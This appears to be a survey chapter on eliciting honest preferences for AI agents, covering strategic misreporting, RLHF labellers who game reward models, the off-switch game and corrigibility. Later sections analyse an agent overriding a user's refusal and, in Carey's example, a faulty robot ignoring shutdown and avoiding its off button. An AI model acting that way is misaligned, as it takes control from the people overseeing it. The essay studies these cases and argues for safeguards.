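Milli and Dragan tested the four pairings on the routes from Ho and colleagues' coloured grid, where each robot had to work out which of the three colours were safe. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better only in simulations of people who were teaching.

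One reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of those participants. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mix of teaching and literal participants, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead, so the real participants must have departed from the teaching model in other ways that the paper doesn't identify.

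A model that blended literal and teaching behaviour predicted people's routes far better than a model of either alone, but it made the pedagogic robot no more accurate. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want. In their example, an ambiguous action comes from goal B two times out of three. The better predictor correctly gives this action the same probability under both goals. But it starts from even odds on the goals, although B accounts for six of the nine observations, so it wrongly rates the goals as equally likely after the action. The worse predictor also starts from even odds, but it exaggerates how often B leads to the action, and the two errors cancel out.

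### When a single signal is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pedagogic robot. Their method starts with a person who acts as if alone and a robot that assumes the person acts this way. It then adds a person who anticipates that robot, and finally a robot that anticipates that person.

They show that a literal robot can face an *inference ceiling*. Suppose that an action is the only good one for the person's real goal, but one of two equally good ones for another goal. If the robot's prior probability for the real goal is *b*, then after seeing the action its probability is at most

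$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't raise this limit. When *b* is below one-third, the result stays below one-half, which is why the person in the block-building game can't correct a robot that is already convinced of the wrong shape. The same limit applies to Ana's yes, which can't raise the literal agent's probability for €4 from one-half to more than two-thirds.

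Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that their final pair, the person who teaches and the robot that expects her to, plays optimally if the best signals for different goals don't overlap and signalling leaves her no worse off. The sample flat meets both conditions because it isn't one of the flats on offer, and each answer then corresponds to only one value of a minute. The method also checks the conditions itself, in time proportional to the number of goals and to the number of actions open to each player.

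The proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational, or very nearly so, which can be a demanding assumption. If a literal robot is almost certain to build the wrong shape whatever the person does, a signal barely improves the result she expects, so only someone who responds to tiny differences would send it reliably. The block-building results come from calculations, without human participants.

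In reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pedagogic robot responds more strongly to what people do and so gives them more control, however accurate its model is. That is true for someone who knows how the robot will interpret her. It doesn't help Ana if she answers literally, because her honest yes can leave her with the far flat when a minute is worth €8 to her. Milli and Dragan study how well a robot does with people as they happen to behave, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study whether a person who understands the robot could always get what she wants.

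The literal reading is the safer default for an agent that hasn't agreed on any signals with its user. An agent that reads answers literally can also get past the ceiling by asking again. If Ana says yes to three different sample flats of this kind, and her answers are independent, the agent becomes 89% sure of €4 and takes the far flat.

### How to make plain answers worthwhile

Ana's agent, unlike a silent block-stacking robot, can explain how it will use her answers. It might say, "I will use your limit to rule flats out, but I will still look for the best value below it." If this is true and she believes it, she has no reason to claim that her limit is €950. The explanation has to be accurate, because the music experiment suggests that people adjust their behaviour after a single sentence about an algorithm.

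Cen, Ilyas and Mądry call an algorithm trustworthy if users gain nothing by being strategic and can count on some minimum benefit. They warn against trying to outwit users, for example by ignoring their likes and tracking how fast they scroll, because users who find out start to scroll strategically too.

Making corrections easy also helps. If Ana can undo the agent's overreaction with one tap, she has less need to guard against it in advance. Haupt and colleagues propose an automatic incognito mode, which lets people look at something without affecting later recommendations. Ana could then open a houseboat listing out of curiosity without being sent more of them.

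The agent can also ask about facts and requests separately. It can ask Ana "Would you live in this flat?" to learn a fact, and "Should I look nearer your office?" to let her make a request. She can say yes to both, so she doesn't have to reject an acceptable flat to get the agent to search nearer her office. If every nearer flat falls through, the agent also has a record that she would take this one.

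The agent can check Ana's answers against her later behaviour. If she rejects the sample flat but then asks to visit two others just as far away, she may have exaggerated, changed her mind or found something else she liked about them. A mismatch can also come from the way the agent asked. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people in the PRISM collection said they valued in chatbot replies with what they rewarded. Their stated priorities matched broad profiles of the replies' qualities, but on average hardly matched the text features the researchers had designed to represent those qualities. Requests about length were more informative, because they tracked how much weight people gave it.

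The agent should therefore compare Ana's visits with a concrete statement, such as the longest commute she would accept, rather than a general claim that location matters to her. It should also tell her that it makes this comparison. Otherwise she may work it out and start choosing her visits to influence the agent.

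## When several people gain by misreporting

An agent with one user can make it safe for that user to answer honestly by pursuing the same goal as the user and explaining how it uses the answers. This is not enough with several users, because one person can gain at another's expense by misreporting, even if everyone understands and trusts the agent.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a flat and ask the agent to set a monthly budget for household spending on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana wants 3, Ben wants 5 and Carla wants 9. If the agent averages their figures, the budget is 5.67, and Carla can raise it to 6 by claiming to want 10. If the agent takes the median (the middle figure), the budget is 5 whether Carla says 9 or 10.

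### Averages and medians

The median works here because the flatmates' preferences are *single-peaked*. The options lie along a line, each person has one favourite, and of two options on the same side of that favourite they prefer the nearer one. Any figure above 5 from Carla leaves the median at 5, and a figure below 5 can only move it further from her 9. Ana can't gain either, for the same reason, and Ben already has his favourite. Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that the rule needs only each person's favourite, and that with an odd number of people the median never loses a majority vote against another option.

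This protection depends on each person liking a budget less the further it is above or below their favorite. Suppose Carla wants 9 so that they can hire a cleaner, but would rather spend 3 than 5 if they can't afford one. If she answers 9 honestly, the budget will be 5, so she does better by answering 3, which lowers it to 3. The agent could refuse to accept preferences like hers, but Conitzer and Walsh observe that this forces people who have them to misreport.

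People can still gain by misreporting if the agent drops the most extreme figures before averaging. Suppose five people want 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9, and the agent drops the highest and lowest figures. The average of the rest is 5.67. If the person who wants 8 says 10 instead, the agent drops the 10 and keeps the 9, and the average rises to 6.

Averaging has some merits even when everyone exaggerates. Ana would say 0, Carla would say 10, Ben would do best by saying 5, and the budget would be 5. Renault and Trannoy (2011) analyse large groups of strategic voters on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average of their true preferences is 0.5, the average vote is within roughly 0.2 of that, while the median could be anywhere on the scale. For example, if 51 people want a budget of 0 and 49 want 10, the median is 0 and the average is 4.9, so averaging gives a large minority some influence.

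But an agent that averages learns little from exaggerated figures. It can tell from Ana's 0 only that she wants a lower budget, and it can't reuse that answer for another decision. Averaging also disadvantages anyone who doesn't realise that exaggerating helps. If Ana honestly says 3 while Carla says 10, the budget moves away from what Ana wants.

*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports a laboratory test of averaging and median rules in which people divided a fixed budget among public projects. When the best strategy under averaging was easy to spot, participants exaggerated, as theory predicts. Theory also predicts that people will often be honest under a median rule adapted to several projects, but the results for that rule were mixed.

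### Why no voting rule works for all preferences

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that the median's success can't extend to every kind of choice. It covers voting rules that always pick a single winner from three or more options and let people rank the options in any order. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

- One fixed person always gets their favourite, whatever the others say.
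- At least one option can never win.
- Someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived this from a more general theorem about games, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975.

An example with two people shows why a compromise between them fails. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between the near, middle and far flats under a rule that lets any of the three win and never rewards lying. Once Ana has voted, Ben's vote decides among the flats that can still win. If he votes honestly, the rule must pick his favourite of these, or he could gain by lying.

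Now suppose that when Ana puts the near flat first, Ben can get the near or far flat but not the middle one. If he ranks them middle, far, near, the far flat wins. If Ana's true ranking is near, middle, far, this is her worst outcome. If she had put the middle flat first, as Ben did, it would have won, because a rule of this kind has to pick a unanimous first choice. So Ana gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption.

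The same argument works if Ben can get the near and middle flats but not the far one. Ana's vote must therefore either leave Ben no choice, so that she decides, or let him choose among all three flats, so that he decides. The full proof also shows that the same person decides whichever flat Ana ranks first, and extends the result to larger groups.

Adding chance to the voting rule doesn't help much. Gibbard later proved that any strategyproof rule that uses chance amounts to a lottery over rules where only one person's vote counts and rules where only two options can win. The flatmates could draw lots for who decides, but they would often miss a compromise that suits all three.

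Misreporting may be impractical when a useful lie is too hard to find. For some voting rules, finding one is NP-hard, as Conitzer and Walsh explain. But Fickinger and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the best lie against a common method of learning from demonstrations. In the demonstrations, the liar exaggerates how much they like or dislike something.

The problem also arises when people report judgements instead of preferences. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) notes that members of an expert panel may misreport their estimates if the panel averages them, and proves a related impossibility theorem for sets of connected questions.

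### Strategic labellers

People who compare replies to train a language model can also be tempted to misreport. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), fitting one reward model to people with different preferences can amount to a Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose three people compare every pair of four replies. Two of them rank the replies C, B, A, D, and Ana ranks them B, C, A, D. With one point for each comparison a reply wins, C scores 8 and B scores 7. If Ana falsely says that A and D are better than C, C falls to 6 and her favourite, B, wins with 7.

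Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem without assuming a Borda count. In their model, each of *k* labellers judges a fixed set of *n* pairs. Labeller *i*'s reward for a reply is a weighted sum of its features,

$$r_i(x) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(x),$$

where φ(*x*) lists how much of each feature the reply has and θ<sub>i</sub> lists the labeller's weights. An honest labeller answers by the Boltzmann model with their true weights, and a strategic one answers as if they had different weights. The system aims for the policy, or way of replying, with the highest average reward across labellers.

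In the simplest example, one labeller cares only about one feature, such as brevity, and the other only about a second, such as friendliness. Reply A scores ½ on both features, and reply B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on friendliness. The first labeller pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes brevity.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first labeller | ½ | ¾ |
| True value to the second labeller | ½ | 0 |
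| True total | 1 | ¾ |
| Total the system sees after the lie | ½ | ¾ |

The system switches from A to B, the liar's reward rises from ½ to ¾, and the other labeller gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against a system designed to help whichever labeller is worst off.

One liar can do much more damage in a large group. Suppose nine of ten labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and the tenth cares only about jokes, also with a weight of 1. Reply A scores 1 on accuracy. Reply B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on jokes and 1.01 on bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the tenth labeller answers as if only bullet points mattered, with a weight of 9, the system calculates a total of 9.09 for B and 9 for A, and picks B. The true total falls from 9 to 0.1, and the liar gains only 0.1.

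The tenth labeller can get the weight of 9 without stating it, by picking the reply with more bullet points almost every time, because a system using the Boltzmann model treats highly consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences. The example only works if a single labeller can claim a preference as strong as those of the other nine combined. Capping the weights would reduce the damage, but it would also understate the preference of someone who really does care that much.

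Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, with *k* people, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best total welfare. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite flat, worth 1 to them. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each, and every other flat is worth almost nothing. Choosing the shared second choice gives a total of 9.9. By Gibbard's theorems, a strategyproof method has to let one person decide, restrict the outcome to two flats, or draw lots between such rules. Letting one person decide gives a total of about 1, and so does drawing lots for who decides. Fixing two flats in advance can do even worse, because they may be flats that nobody wants.

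The bound describes the worst case. If most people have the same favourite, letting one person decide may do little harm. More data can't remove the bound, however, because it applies even when the method has everyone's exact reports.

### A median of reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the bound by restricting the problem. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

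1. For each labeller, it finds the weights that best explain that person's comparisons.
2. It draws a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights the person reported. The region shrinks as the person makes more comparisons.
3. It considers every way of picking one set of weights from each labeller's region, and takes the median of each feature's weights separately. This gives a set of possible medians.
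4. It scores each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. It chooses the policy with the best score.

The main assumption is that the system can vary each feature independently, for instance making replies shorter without making them less friendly. Each labeller then wants each feature turned either all the way up or all the way down, and with perfect data the system turns a feature up if its median weight is positive and down if it is negative. Someone who wants more jokes gains nothing by exaggerating. If the median weight on jokes is positive, they already have what they want, and if it is negative, reporting a larger positive weight doesn't change the median. The assumption failed in the bullet-point example because the features came in fixed bundles.

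With real data, errors in the estimates leave some room for profitable lies. For *d* features, with probability at least 1 − δ, labeller *i* can gain at most

$$C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where *C* is a constant and κ<sub>i</sub> is small if the labeller's comparisons cover all the features well. If none of the pairs differ in how many jokes they contain, the algorithm can't learn what the labeller thinks of jokes, and the guarantee is worthless. If the comparisons cover the features equally well, four times as many of them halve the limit.

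The learned policy's shortfall from the best average reward is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where κ\* measures how well the comparisons cover the features that matter to the best policy. The left-hand term comes from using a median instead of an average, and shrinks as labellers join. The right-hand term comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labellers. To keep it from growing when the number of labellers rises tenfold, each of them has to make about a hundred times as many comparisons.

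This result also requires that labellers' weights come independently from the same distribution, and its proof relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labellers grows. That is true if opinions are spread symmetrically, but can fail otherwise. Suppose 60% of labellers mildly like jokes, with a weight of 1, and 40% strongly dislike them, with a weight of −3. The average weight is −0.6, so the best policy avoids jokes, but the median is 1, so the algorithm would add as many jokes as possible. Recruiting more labellers with the same mix of opinions wouldn't change this.

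### Charging people for their effect on others

Payments are another way around the theorem, because people can show how much they care by how much they would pay. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, the agent picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss their presence causes the others.

Suppose the flatmates must move to either a near or a far flat. After rent, Ana values the near flat at €50 a month more than the far one, while Ben values it at €30 less and Carla at €10 less. The total is €10 in favour of the near flat, so the agent chooses it. Without Ana, the agent would have chosen the far flat, and Ben and Carla would together have been €40 a month better off. Ana therefore pays €40 a month and keeps a net gain of €10. Ben and Carla pay nothing because they don't change the outcome.

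| What the near flat is really worth to Ana | What she reports | Flat chosen | Her payment | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €50 | Near | €40 | €10 |
| €50 | €200 | Near | €40 | €10 |
| €50 | €30 | Far | €0 | €0 |
| €35 | €35 | Far | €0 | €0 |
| €35 | €200 | Near | €40 | −€5 |

Ana can't gain by lying because the size of her payment depends only on what the others report. Her report only determines whether she gets the near flat at that price, and if she answers honestly, she gets it exactly when it is worth that price to her.

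The agent can't give her €40 payment to Ben and Carla, though, because Ben could then raise it to €49 by claiming that the near flat costs him €39 a month. The rule also fails if people collude. If Ben and Carla each claim a loss of €200, the far flat wins, and neither pays anything because the other's claim alone would have been enough. Payments also favour people with more money, for whom €40 is a smaller sacrifice.

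*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to groups that share the cost of training one language model, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. If the provider maximises total reported value and charges nothing, a group can almost always gain by lying. For example, it can understate the value of the outputs it likes least, which pushes the shared model towards the ones it likes most.

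Sun and colleagues prove that a version of the VCG payment makes honesty each group's best strategy, whatever the others report, and that when the reported reward models contain small errors, a group can gain only a little by lying. The approach is better suited to hospitals that already pay for a service than to individual users. Calculating each group's charge requires working out how well the other groups would have done without it, which in principle means training another model.

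### Scoring answers against other people's

VCG payments work when people care about the outcome and have money to spend on it. *Peer prediction* is meant for paid respondents whose answers nobody can check. It scores each person's answers by comparing them with other people's.

Paying people to agree with the majority would be a mistake, because anyone who thinks they hold a minority view would hide it. The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by asking each person for their own answer and for a guess at what share of people will give each answer. An answer then scores

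$$\ln \frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}},$$

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 40% of renters say they would pay €150 more for a shorter commute, and the average prediction was 30%. A yes scores ln(40/30) = 0.29. If the average prediction for no was 70%, a no scores ln(60/70) = −0.15, although it was the more common answer.

Answering honestly raises a person's expected score because people tend to treat their own view as evidence about everyone else's. A renter who would pay the €150 expects more people to say yes than a renter who wouldn't. She also knows that other people's predictions will bring the average prediction below hers, so she expects yes to be more common than predicted. A renter who wouldn't pay expects no to score high for the same reason.

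Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. They had invented 24 of these. They told one group that the top third of scorers would earn $25 each and that honesty would improve their scores. They asked a control group to answer honestly and told them that a random third would get $25 each. The first group claimed to recognise fewer invented terms than the control group and about as many real ones.

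The result held when both groups also received ten cents for every term they claimed to recognise, but this was a weak temptation. Claiming all 24 invented terms would have earned $2.40, far less than the $25 prize. If Ana can gain €50 a month by misleading the agent, the score would have to be worth more than that to her.

The theory also requires a group large enough that no single answer affects the totals, and three flatmates are clearly too few. It assumes, too, that people with the same opinion make the same predictions. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, but the method worked in their experiments.

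Another weakness is that honesty is a best response only if others are honest too. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that when two people answer one yes-or-no question and report nothing else, any scoring rule that has an honest equilibrium also has one in which their answers carry no information and they earn more. Methods that use several questions can fix this. They measure how often a person's answers match others' answers to the same question and subtract how often they match others' answers to unrelated questions, so people who always say yes earn nothing.

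*Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts peer prediction to comparisons. If A is better than B, a third option C should beat B more often than it beats A. Other people's comparisons of C with A and with B can therefore help score someone's answer about A and B, even if nobody knows the right answer.

### When misleading the agent costs something

Fickinger and colleagues look for situations in which lying itself has a downside for the liar. In their multi-principal assistance games, several people first act for themselves while the agent watches, and the agent then acts for the whole group. A person who chooses an action to mislead the agent also gets the results of that action.

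Suppose the agent watches what temperature each flatmate sets when home alone, then controls the flat's heating over the winter. Carla likes 21 degrees but could set 24 to raise the temperature the agent chooses. If each overheated evening is as bad for her as losing €1 and a warmer winter is worth €20 to her, she gains by setting 24 if the agent watches ten of her evenings, but not if it watches thirty.

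In general, each person maximises

$$w\,R_i(\text{own action}) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\text{agent's action})\big],$$

where *w* is the weight they put on the direct results of their own action. For a single choice with whole-number rewards from 0 to *M*, someone who doesn't take their favourite action loses at least *w*, and can gain at most *M* from the agent. If *w* is greater than *M*, nobody gains by misleading the agent, however it combines what it has seen.

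When rewards can take any value, the required *w* grows as the gap between a person's two best options shrinks, because the person then loses almost nothing by pretending to prefer the second-best option. A *w* below the required level still helps. For a vote between three options with three voters and random tie-breaks, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a third of the possible preferences allow a profitable lie when votes have no direct consequences. The share falls to a ninth if voters care as much about the direct results of their own vote as about the outcome.

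The method takes time, and Fickinger and colleagues expect people to serve their own preferences rather than the group's while it runs. It also depends on each person suffering the consequences of their own lie. If Ana is at home when Carla overheats the flat, Ana shares the discomfort.

### Strategists, saboteurs and sincere minorities

All these methods assume that people misreport to get something they value, and stop when misreporting no longer helps them get it. But a saboteur may want the system to fail, or just enjoy the result. Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its users. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to post racist comments. A charge or a lost bonus might not have deterred them, because the offensive posts were their reward.

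To guard against saboteurs, the agent needs to limit how much influence any small group can have. The median does this only partly. If two saboteurs join the three flatmates and both say 10, the budget rises from 5 to 9. It can't go above the highest honest figure as long as the saboteurs are outnumbered, but that limit does little to help Ana. Kleine Buening and colleagues explain that researchers studying this threat usually assume an attacker controls a limited share of the data, without considering what the attacker wants.

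Removing people whose answers look unusual, as a defence against misreporting, can exclude a sincere minority, just as filtering by consistency can. In the budget example, such a filter would remove Carla's honest 9 first because it is furthest from the others. If she knew about the filter, she could say 7 to get past it, so filtering can also lead honest people to misreport.

Filtering out annotators who often disagree with the majority can remove careful people before careless ones. Suppose the majority label is "acceptable" for 80% of comments. Someone who clicks "acceptable" every time without reading agrees with the majority 80% of the time, while a careful annotator who sincerely disagrees on a quarter of all comments agrees only 75% of the time.

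*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports tests of filters meant to remove spammers from subjective labeling data. Most spammers' labels resembled those of good annotators, and spammers were often less random than everyone else. With most of the methods tested, removing more people reduced the range of opinions without improving spam detection. The paper concludes that such filters work best when they remove very few people.

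*NUTMEG* (2025) instead uses information about which group each annotator belongs to. It treats disagreement with the majority as a real difference of opinion if members of a group disagree in the same way, and as spam if the disagreement is scattered. In simulations, it recovered the correct labels for both the majority and a minority with a quarter as much data. It works less well when too few members of the minority have labelled an item, and its estimate of the rate of real disagreement is inaccurate when that rate is very high or very low.

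Coordinated saboteurs would also disagree with the majority in the same way, so a model like this could mistake them for a sincere minority, especially if they all claim to belong to the same group. Since labels alone may not distinguish the two, the agent could ask the same people further questions and promise not to use the answers in training. People with a sincere minority view would have no reason to change their answers, but strategists who believed the promise would no longer gain by exaggerating. Saboteurs might still answer falsely to avoid being identified.

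## Deciding whether to act, ask again or follow the answer

Even an agent that serves only Ana has to decide whether to follow her answer, ask again, or act on its own estimate if it thinks she has made a mistake.

### What asking is worth

Suppose the agent has found a flat and can sign a one-year lease. There is a 90% chance that the lease is worth +10 units to Ana and a 10% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because she couldn't stand the noise from the street. Not signing is worth 0. Signing at once is therefore worth

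$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7.$$

The agent could instead ask "Shall I sign?" and do as she says. If her error rate is *e*, she accepts a good lease with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so asking and obeying is worth

$$0.9(1-e) \times 10 - 0.1e \times 20 = 9 - 11e.$$

Obeying Ana's answer beats signing at once only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. At an error rate of 20%, obeying is worth 6.8. After a "no", the agent should still be 69% confident that the lease is good, and signing would be worth 0.8 on average. An agent that maximises expected value would sign the lease whatever Ana said, so asking her once has no value.

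Asking again can restore it. If her errors are independent, a second "no" lowers the probability of a good lease to 36%, and signing would then lose 9.2 units on average. The agent could sign after a "yes", ask again after a "no", and drop the lease only after a second "no". It has no reason to ask again after a "yes", because a later "no" would only return the probability to the original 90%, and the agent would still sign.

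| Ana's error rate | Sign at once | Obey the first answer | Ask again after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0 | 8.45 | 8.8 |
| 14.6% | 7.0 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 40% | 7.0 | 4.6 | 6.3 |

These figures don't include the annoyance of being questioned. A second question can also pressure her, as it did the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed. Asking what she disliked is better than repeating "Are you sure?", because her reason may show whether she misread something.

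### When the agent underestimates Ana

If the agent assumes an error rate of 20% but Ana's true rate is 5%, it signs even when she says "no" and gets 7 units on average. Obeying her would have brought 8.45. She says "no" only 14% of the time, so the average loss of 1.45 units amounts to about 10 units per override, although the agent calculates a small gain each time.

The opposite mistake, underestimating Ana's error rate, loses less here. An agent that assumes 5% when the true rate is 20% obeys her and loses 0.2 units compared with signing at once. Her error rate would have to reach 31% before obeying her lost as much as overriding her does at 5%. The lease example doesn't show that obedience is always the safer mistake, because with other stakes it could lose more.

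### The off-switch game

Researchers have debated the same choice in a setting with higher stakes, where a person wants to switch an AI system off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the worry that a system with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, a robot can act at once (worth *U* to the person), switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to maximise the person's utility, but it doesn't know *U*.

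If the person is rational, she lets the robot act only when *U* is positive. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative. If Ana makes no errors about the lease, waiting is worth 9 − 7 = 2 units more than signing. A robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn from the person, so it will defer to her only if it expects her never to make a mistake.

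Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the person err, using the Boltzmann model. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here π(*U*) is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The σ² term measures how closely her decisions follow the value of the action. The other term is the loss if she overruled the robot just as often but at random. The same split works for the lease if we replace the σ² term by the covariance between her decision and the lease's value:

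$$2.7(1-2e) - 7(0.1 + 0.8e) = 2 - 11e.$$

At an error rate of 20% this is 1.62 − 1.82 = −0.2, so the agent doesn't wait for her.

Designers can't solve this by making the agent doubt itself more than the evidence warrants. If Ana's agent lowered its confidence from 90% to 60%, it would obey her even if she erred 20% of the time. But if it couldn't reach her, it would turn down a lease worth 7 units on average. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the person did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

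Their result also requires the person to be the only source of information about *U*. They note that if there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will obey a shutdown request under certain conditions, one of which is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Ana's mistaken refusals would break that condition.

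### When obedience loses value

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate over whether this kind of deference, which depends on what the agent believes, is desirable or a flaw. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue for such deference. In their model, a person gives an order in each round, and the robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what she values. It may then carry out the latest order or do something else.

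A robot with a correct model of the person provably does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys, and strictly better if the person ever gives a wrong order. As it learns, it comes to disobey only the wrong orders. Its long-run advantage over the obedient robot is larger when the person errs more, but it also learns more slowly from such a person.

Milli and colleagues also examine what happens when the model is wrong, for example about how reliable the person is. Such a mistake can change what a robot does if it combines her orders with a prior, as it did for Ana's lease. It doesn't affect a robot that uses no prior and picks the values that best explain her orders. After Ana's "no", this robot would conclude that the lease is bad whether it assumed an error rate of 5% or 20%. It would obey her, and lose 0.2 units by doing so if the true rate is 20%.

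A more serious mistake is to leave out something the person cares about. Suppose Ana's bad knee makes her refuse flats without a lift, but the agent's model includes only rent and travel time, so her refusals look like errors. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding unnecessary features made robots obey more than they needed to, but they still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

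Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys some orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether each one is consistent with its model. If Ana picks a flat that is both more expensive and farther away than another, her choice doesn't fit any value she might place on a minute, so the model must lack something. A robot that finds many such orders keeps obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

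### When the agent's model is broken

Carey (2017) replies in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an off switch is meant for cases where everything else has failed, including the agent's model of what people want. The theorems favouring deference don't cover these cases because they assume that the agent's beliefs about the person's values are correct.

In Carey's main example, a programming error gives the robot a reward function with the wrong sign 10% of the time. Independently, there is a 50% chance that a certain action would lose the person 50 units. With the wrong sign, the robot calculates that this action gains 54 units. Both happen in 5% of cases, and the robot then ignores both her orders and the shutdown command, because no answer she gives can change the sign. These cases lower the expected value by 2.5 units. The person can never gain more than 2 units, so the expected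 value is negative whatever she does.

If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can get 1 unit when it works properly and 0 when it is faulty, which averages 0.9 if the robot works 90% of the time. But a faulty robot that can avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works will do so. A large reward for shutting down makes a working robot shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing leaves it indifferent, so even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make it do so.

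Carey also objects to Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly and passes the test, then performs the bad action every time. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module whose code people can verify and which works even when the rest of the system is wrong. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

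The two sides' mathematical results are compatible, but they disagree about how far designers can rely on an agent's model to include the truth, or on the agent to detect when it doesn't. Carey's examples show that failure is possible but don't estimate how often it happens. If the sign error occurred 1% of the time instead of 10%, Carey's first game, which has no off switch, would be worth about +1.2 to the person. For Ana's agent, though, errors in the response model are common, because people's reliability varies with the question, their mood and how tired they are. That favours obeying her refusals whenever doing nothing is safe.

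### Rules for refusals

A simple safeguard is to cap the error rate that the agent may assume for an explicit refusal. With a cap of 10%, it would obey Ana's "no" to the lease. The cap fails if the agent is also overconfident about the lease. If it was 99% sure before she answered, it would still be 92% sure after her "no" and would sign.

Under a firmer rule, a refusal blocks the action until Ana lifts it herself, though the agent may ask once more and give its reason. If the 99% is justified and her error rate is 10%, signing at once is worth 9.7 units and obeying her first answer is worth 8.9. If her errors are also independent, asking again after a "no" and obeying the second answer is worth just under 9.8, so the rule no longer does worse than signing at once.

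*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats such rules more formally. It proves that no single reward can make an agent meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every situation within a broad class. The paper instead uses several separate rewards, ranked by priority. The safety rewards come first and act as hard constraints, so the agent never weighs obeying a shutdown command against finishing its task.

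A refusal is a safe default only if stopping is harmless. If the agent has already given notice on Ana's old flat, a mistaken "no" to the new lease could leave her without a home. The agent should therefore get her consent to the whole plan before it starts.

### Confirmation before irreversible acts

Asking people to approve everything doesn't work, because they stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files, including 105 in which problems with user approval contributed. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The review covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how much damage approval prevents.

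*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common compromise. The system sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them. It blocks some outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to the user. For example, agents on the scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) can read logs without asking, but they must always ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Ana's agent could search listings freely, ask before booking a visit that takes up her afternoon, and never sign a lease without an explicit "yes".

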